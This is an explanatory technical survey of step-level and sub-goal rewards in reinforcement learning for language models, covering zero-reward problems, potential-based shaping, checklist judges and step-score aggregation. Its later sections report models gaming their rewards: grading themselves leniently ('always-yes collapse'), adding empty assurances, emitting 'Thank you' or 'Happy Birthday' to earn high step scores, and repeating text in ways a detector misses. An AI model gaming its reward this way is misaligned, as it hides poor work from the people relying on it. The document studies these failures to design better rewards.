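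By default, the robot receives progress scores only for successful attempts, so the 1.8-fold saving is evidence of learning more from successes rather than learning from failures. Failed attempts need care because, in terminal tasks, their scores rose almost as steadily as those of successful attempts. The rank correlation between step order and score was 0.77 for failures and 0.85 for successes. The savings also don't count the judge's work, which on MATH is roughly 30 or more comparisons for each group of 16 answers.

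Choosing the weight for a learned score is a problem for other methods too. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose overall score rose from 0.284 to 0.413 with outcome rewards. Adding a process reward model at a fixed weight lowered the results on three of the four task types. Gradually reducing the weight during training raised the overall score to 0.447.

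### What happens when no attempt succeeds

These experiments started with models that succeeded at least some of the time. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested what happens when a model never succeeds. The task is to find a path in a star-shaped graph, where several branches lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections and names the node at the end of one branch, and the model must write the path to it from the centre. In a small example with node 4 at the centre, the path to node 7 is 4, 2, 7. The hard version has ten branches of length ten. The task needs no outside knowledge, and a program can generate it at any difficulty.

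The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the hard version. Prakash and Buvanesh tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, with only an outcome reward.
- VinePPO, with three continuations per point and later with more.
- Progress rewards, with four attempts by the starting model as the prover. They ran the prover directly instead of training a model to predict its progress.
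- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which encourages varied answers by rewarding the model for getting at least one of N attempts right.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO and progress rewards made each update about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained with them for about five times as long, but the success rate was still zero. Faulty code was probably not the cause, because all four methods worked on a version with three branches of length three, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time. In that version, VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO.

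They then computed the progress rewards with stronger provers, which solved the hard version about 65% and 85% of the time. Now 50–60% of the steps had a nonzero advantage, but the policy still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the policy. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a model that can't carry out the rest of the solution.

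Easier problems worked where the denser rewards had failed. Using Dr. GRPO and an outcome reward, Prakash and Buvanesh trained on equal shares of hard and easier graphs:

| Training problems | Result on the hard version |
|---|---|
| Hard only | Never solved |
| Hard, plus two branches of length five | Not learned |
| Hard, plus five branches of length two | Not learned |
| Hard, plus five branches of length five | About 85% solved |
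| Hard, plus all three easier versions | Learned |
| Five branches of length five only | About 65% solved |

With two branches, the model learned to explore two and then answer, which isn't enough when there are ten. With branches of length two, it could look up the answer in the list and never had to backtrack. Graphs with five branches of length five required it both to follow a branch to its end and to try another. Similarly, the easier problems in DELTA's intermediate families helped only if they called for the same method. Mixing all the easier versions avoids having to guess which one is right.

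In the last row, a model that trained on no hard graphs solved most of them, so by that point the hard version was no longer a zero-reward problem. Unlike the sub-problems in TD-Grokking's trees, the easier graphs are not parts of the hard problem. In a blog post about the same experiment, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) mention that fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful attempts also helped.

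Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one artificial task, using their own code for several of the methods. They leave open whether the result applies to mathematics or programming. The failure of the step estimates is easier to generalize, however, because it follows from how the estimates work.

### Why the estimates are all zero

If a model writes the beginning of a solution and then finishes it again from that point, the beginning and the new ending together are another sample from the same model. On average, then, a continuation succeeds exactly as often as a fresh attempt. In the ten-step chain, a continuation from a correct fifth step succeeds once in 32 tries, but only one attempt in 32 gets the first five steps right, so the average is still 1 in 1,024. Continuations require the model to generate less text, but on average they are no more likely to produce a first success.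 If the model can't succeed at all, every estimate is zero, and so is every difference between them.

A separate prover avoids this only if it can succeed where the policy fails, and the graph experiment shows that even that may not be enough. An exact local verifier doesn't depend on later success. Lean can accept a lemma even if the theorem remains unproved, SCOPE-RL can check a sub-answer even if the final answer is wrong, and a program can pass one test while failing the rest. As with any sub-goal reward, some rollouts must still pass a check that others fail.

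The graph task would allow such a check too. A program could count how many moves in the proposed path follow real connections, so a model that sometimes invents connections would get a signal before it ever reached the target. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test this, and it would have a clear limit, because a path down the wrong branch could score as high as one down the right branch. The reward would teach the model to follow a branch without errors, but the model would still need the final check to learn which branch to choose.

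A learned judge can also give different scores to attempts that all fail. If every answer in a group is wrong and equally well formatted, dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO's usual formula cancels the small weight of 0.1 on the judge's score. The judge's ranking alone then determines a full-sized update. The judge therefore has the most influence on zero-reward problems, where no correct answer is available to check its scores against.

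## When rewarding sub-goals teaches the wrong behaviour

Rewarding sub-goals can teach a model the wrong behaviour even when every check is accurate. Suppose a task has five sub-goals, each worth a fifth of the reward, the last of which is completing the task. Strategy A always meets the first four but never the last, so it earns 0.8. Strategy B meets all five 70% of the time and none the rest of the time, so it earns 0.7 on average. Training therefore favours A, even though only B ever completes the task.

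GRPO doesn't correct this. If half of the rollouts in a large group follow each strategy, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. An A rollout gets an advantage of +0.15. A B rollout gets +0.76 if it succeeds and −2.29 if it fails, for an average of −0.15, so the model shifts towards A. It would shift towards B if B succeeded more than 80% of the time. Partial credit is therefore most misleading while the full solution is still unreliable, which is also when it is most needed.

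### Extra rewards that cancel out

Researchers ran into this problem long before language models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and it learned to circle its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for each move, earns 3 extra points for a move in the right direction, and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A move forward therefore gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains a point per round trip and can eventually collect more than 100 points without reaching the goal.

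Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their method, potential-based reward shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can measure progress. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, and γ = 1 means no discounting. In the bicycle example, the potential could rise by 3 with each move towards the goal. A move away then costs 3 extra points, so a round trip gives +2 and −4 and no longer pays.

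For an attempt that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the last potential is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them, because the value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

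The guarantee holds only if the extra reward uses the same γ as the task and the potential depends only on the state, which for a language model can be the entire text so far. Without discounting, every attempt must also eventually end.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential must also be zero wherever an attempt stops. In the paper's counterexample, one ending earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while another earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, entering the first gives 900 and entering the second gives 109, so the agent learns to choose the worse ending. Setting the potential to zero at the end prevents this, including when an attempt ends because it runs out of time.

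A plain count of sub-goals breaks this last condition. Let the potential be the share of sub-goals met so far, with no discounting. Each new sub-goal adds 0.2, and the additions sum to the share met at the end. This is ordinary partial credit, which omits the final subtraction. With that subtraction, strategy A's rewards would be 0.2 four times and then -0.8 when the attempt ended, for a total of 0. The extra rewards in a successful B attempt would also sum to 0, but the task's own reward of 1 would remain, so B would average 0.7. MiRA's web agent kept its progress reward when a task failed, so MiRA would lack the guarantee even with the discount factor in its formula.

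### What the guarantee costs

Potential-based terms preserve the best policy because they cancel over a rollout, but this cancellation also gives every failed rollout on a problem the same total reward. GRPO therefore still makes no update on a problem where every rollout fails.

Giving the extra rewards step by step doesn't change this on average. From any step onward, the remaining extra rewards sum to the negative of the current potential, whichever action comes next. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of notes on the theory, points out that the advantage of each action therefore stays the same. Subtracting a well-chosen potential can reduce noise, as a good critic does, but if no attempt ever succeeds, the average update is zero.

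Potential-based terms help most in algorithms that look only a few steps ahead, because the potential supplies an estimate of what comes later. The notes cite a result that such a learner can get the same benefit by starting with the potential as its estimate of future reward. A good potential is therefore close to the true expected reward from each state. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent on a grid has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal, at a cost of 1 per step. The potential is

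Φ(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of sub-goals met and t is an estimate of the number of steps the task takes. With t = 40 and two flags collected, the potential is −20, a guess that about 20 steps remain.

In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the sub-goals for small agents in simulated worlds such as Minecraft. The potential was the number of the plan's sub-goals that the agent had met. They report a significant gain in sample efficiency with three learning algorithms. But when the language model planned individual moves without a checker, its plans were incomplete and gave the agents no useful guidance. The published formula also leaves out the discount factor, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply if γ is below 1.

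### When other step rewards are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, which is that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some task. A particular reward may still be safe for a particular task. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition. Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far. Every policy that maximizes the process reward also maximizes the outcome if and only if

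A_process(h) ⊆ A_outcome(h) for every history h

Here A_process(h) is the set of actions that lead to the highest total process reward, and A_outcome(h) is the set that lead to the best expected outcome. The condition fails at the first decision in the five-sub-goal example, where partial credit favours A but B leads to the best expected outcome. It also fails when a good action and a bad one tie for the highest total process reward, because a policy could then choose either.

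This nearly restates the question, and checking it requires knowing the best actions, which nobody knows for a hard mathematics problem. Wu and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. If every bad action has an outcome value at least g below the best, a process reward is safe as long as it misstates the value of every action by less than g/2. In the example, g is 0.7, so the error must be less than 0.35, but partial credit overvalues A by 0.8.

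One test of the condition used a task simple enough for a program to calculate the best policy. The agent has to identify a hidden value, and before answering it can call tools for noisy evidence, with a penalty for each call. Small models trained on the outcome behaved much like the best policy. When they were rewarded for the immediate progress from each tool call, they behaved more like a rule that looks only one call ahead. A potential-based reward whose small errors also cancelled kept them close to the best policy.

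Wu and colleagues then varied how much credit each action received for later progress, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The learned choices shifted from the short-sighted rule to the best policy between 0.5 and 0.7, and violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. The short-sighted behaviour therefore came from cutting off credit for later progress. VPR's reward for each move carries the same risk. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters showed the same contrast between outcome rewards and one-step rewards. All of these experiments used step rewards that a program calculated, so they don't show what happens when a learned judge makes mistakes.

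### Checklists judged by a model

Many requests have several requirements and no exact checker. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each request into a checklist of yes/no questions, usually five to eight. For a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the questions cover the number of points, the subject and the forbidden word. A judge model answers each question separately, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

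They trained Cohere's Command R7B, a small language model, with GRPO. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, and two versions of gpt-oss served as judges. The test was IFEval, a set of 541 requests whose requirements a program can check, so the final scores don't depend on a judge:

| Reward in training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
| Single judgement, 20B judge | 80.8% |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.2% |
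| Single judgement, 120B judge | 85.6% |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.0% |
| Exact program checks | 88.9% |

The checklist added 3.4 points over a single pass/fail judgement with the smaller judge. It gave no clear gain with the larger judge, where the difference of 0.6 points is too small to mean much because the scores come from the best of several learning rates. Dash and colleagues had predicted that checklists would help most when the single judgement is noisy. If the judge's errors on different questions are independent, averaging its answers to K questions divides the variance by about K, but it also gives credit to incomplete responses.

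One can see both effects by applying their measured error rates to strategies A and B. The 20B judge accepted 87.3% of the requirements that an answer met and 28.3% of those it missed. When it judged whole answers, it accepted 47.7% of the correct ones and 33.8% of the wrong ones. With five requirements, the average rewards would be:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 0.76 | 0.70 |
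| Single judgement | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The single judgement ranks the strategies correctly despite being much noisier than the checklist, which ranks them wrongly. More questions or votes would reduce the noise but not the checklist's bias. Dash and colleagues estimate that the bias was small enough to meet their condition on 81.5% of the initial model's answers, so near misses like A's were probably uncommon at the start of training, though training could make them more common. The 47.7% figure may understate the single judgement's accuracy, because a judge can reject an answer for a factual weakness that IFEval's program ignores.

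The quality of the checklist mattered at least as much as the size of the judge. After 200 training steps with the 20B judge, the score was 75.1% with checklists written by the initial Command R7B, 82.4% with DeepSeek-R1's, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. Switching to the 120B judge raised the score with DeepSeek-R1's checklists by only 1.6 points. But when Command R7B judged answers against those same checklists, training produced no gain.

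### Models that grade themselves

Using one model as both writer and judge avoids the need for a second model, but the same update that improves the answers can also raise the reward by making the grading more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse". When they trained Command R7B on its own judgements without safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

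Their remedy has three parts. First, the model also trains as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers when its repeated votes largely agree. Second, it votes several times on each checklist question. Third, a penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on answers that failed at least one question.

With labelled examples, three votes and a strong penalty, the score reached 74.8%. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, using the model's own recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. The whole remedy gained about three points, compared with 11 for the best outside judge with a checklist. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedy would still prevent collapse at step 400.

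*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar collapse in mathematical reasoning. Accuracy first rose, then dropped sharply while the self-judged reward kept increasing. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that no other answer was possible. Giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the problems stabilized training.

### Adding up step scores or taking the worst

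Models can exploit learned step scores in similar ways. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique other models' answers and rewarded for matching human critiques. At first the reward measured how many of the human points it covered, and the model produced far too many critiques. A later version of the reward balanced coverage against precision, but after long training the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the judge to check for repetition first. T1's growing attempts and the degenerate sub-goals in the programming-by-example experiment also show that a model can exploit a reward for intermediate work.

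Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace much of the problem to the habit of adding up step scores. Their alternative credits each step with the worst score from that point on, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. Here are both methods on the pen problem, with made-up scores:

| Line | Step score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
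| 14 × 3 = 42 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| 10% of 42 is 4.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| 42 − 4.4 = 37.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

If the reward is the sum of the line scores, the failed attempt gets +0.7, and adding four lines that restate the question, each scoring +0.9, would raise this to +4.3. If the reward is the minimum line score, the attempt gets −0.8 however many such lines it contains. But the minimum is less useful for locating the mistake, because it penalizes the correct first line as much as the line with the mistake.

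Cheng and colleagues trained a step-scoring model on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. When they used the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. The model had learned to write high-scoring planning steps without ever solving the problem. By training step 80, its average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. When they used the lowest step score instead, the average rose to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from exact answer checks alone.

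Training with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps as training with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Both methods sampled 512 rollouts per training step, so the number of rollouts fell by the same proportion. This comparison excludes the human labels and the training of the step-scoring model.

Using the minimum step score delayed the gaming but did not end it. Around step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the step-scoring model gave these replies high scores. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scoring model rates each step without information about whether anything follows. Using the minimum may add to the problem, since an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged.

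Adding exact answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3%. That is five points higher than with answer checks alone, but the lead shrinks to 0.6 points without one small test, AMC 2023. On two other starting models, the lead without that test is about 3.4 points, so the combination does seem to help.

### What each remedy gives up

Strategy B earns 0.70 on average with each of these remedies, but strategy A's reward varies:

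| Remedy | Strategy A earns | What the remedy gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit only if the final answer is correct | 0 | Any signal from failed attempts |
| Half of the reward reserved for full completion | 0.40 | Some of the credit for partial progress |
| Credit that stops at the first error | 0.80 | Credit for some valid solutions by other routes |
| Switch to the strict reward | 0.80, then 0 | Partial credit after the switch |
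| Potential-based terms | 0 | Any difference between the totals of failed attempts |
| Minimum of the scores | 0 | Credit for good steps before the worst one |
| More accurate checks | 0.80 | Extra computation or human work |

Requiring a correct final answer is the simplest way to rule out A, but it removes partial credit on problems where no attempt succeeds. Taking the minimum of the sub-goal scores has the same drawback when the checks are pass/fail, because the minimum is zero unless every sub-goal passes.

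Reserving part of the reward for completion keeps some signal, but the share needed depends on how often the full solution works. In the example, a share above 12.5% puts B ahead. If B succeeded only 10% of the time, the share would need to exceed 87.5%. Even then, in groups where every attempt fails, GRPO would give A full-sized positive updates whenever it scored higher than the others.

SCOPE-RL's rule of stopping at the first error addresses correct answers reached by luck after a mistake. It doesn't affect A, which makes no mistake until the last sub-goal.

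The success of DELTA's switch from partial credit to the strict reward depends on when it happens. If B still accounts for 5% of rollouts at the switch, about a quarter of groups of eight will contain a success. If B's share has fallen to 0.1%, only about one group in 180 will. A long warm-up on partial credit could therefore teach the model to meet the first four sub-goals so reliably that there are almost no successes for the strict reward to reinforce.

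Potential-based reward terms are the only remedy here proven to leave the best policy unchanged, even if the potential measures progress poorly. But the proof does not guarantee that a limited training run will find that policy. These terms suit tasks where some attempts succeed and the hard part is judging the steps.

More accurate checks are the obvious remedy for lenient judges and inflated step scores, but they can't fix A, which really does meet four sub-goals. They can also add weaknesses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that every extra reward term gives the policy something else to exploit. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in one run, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that still passed the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates. They then used a program that measures repeated text to give such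 answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program didn't detect.
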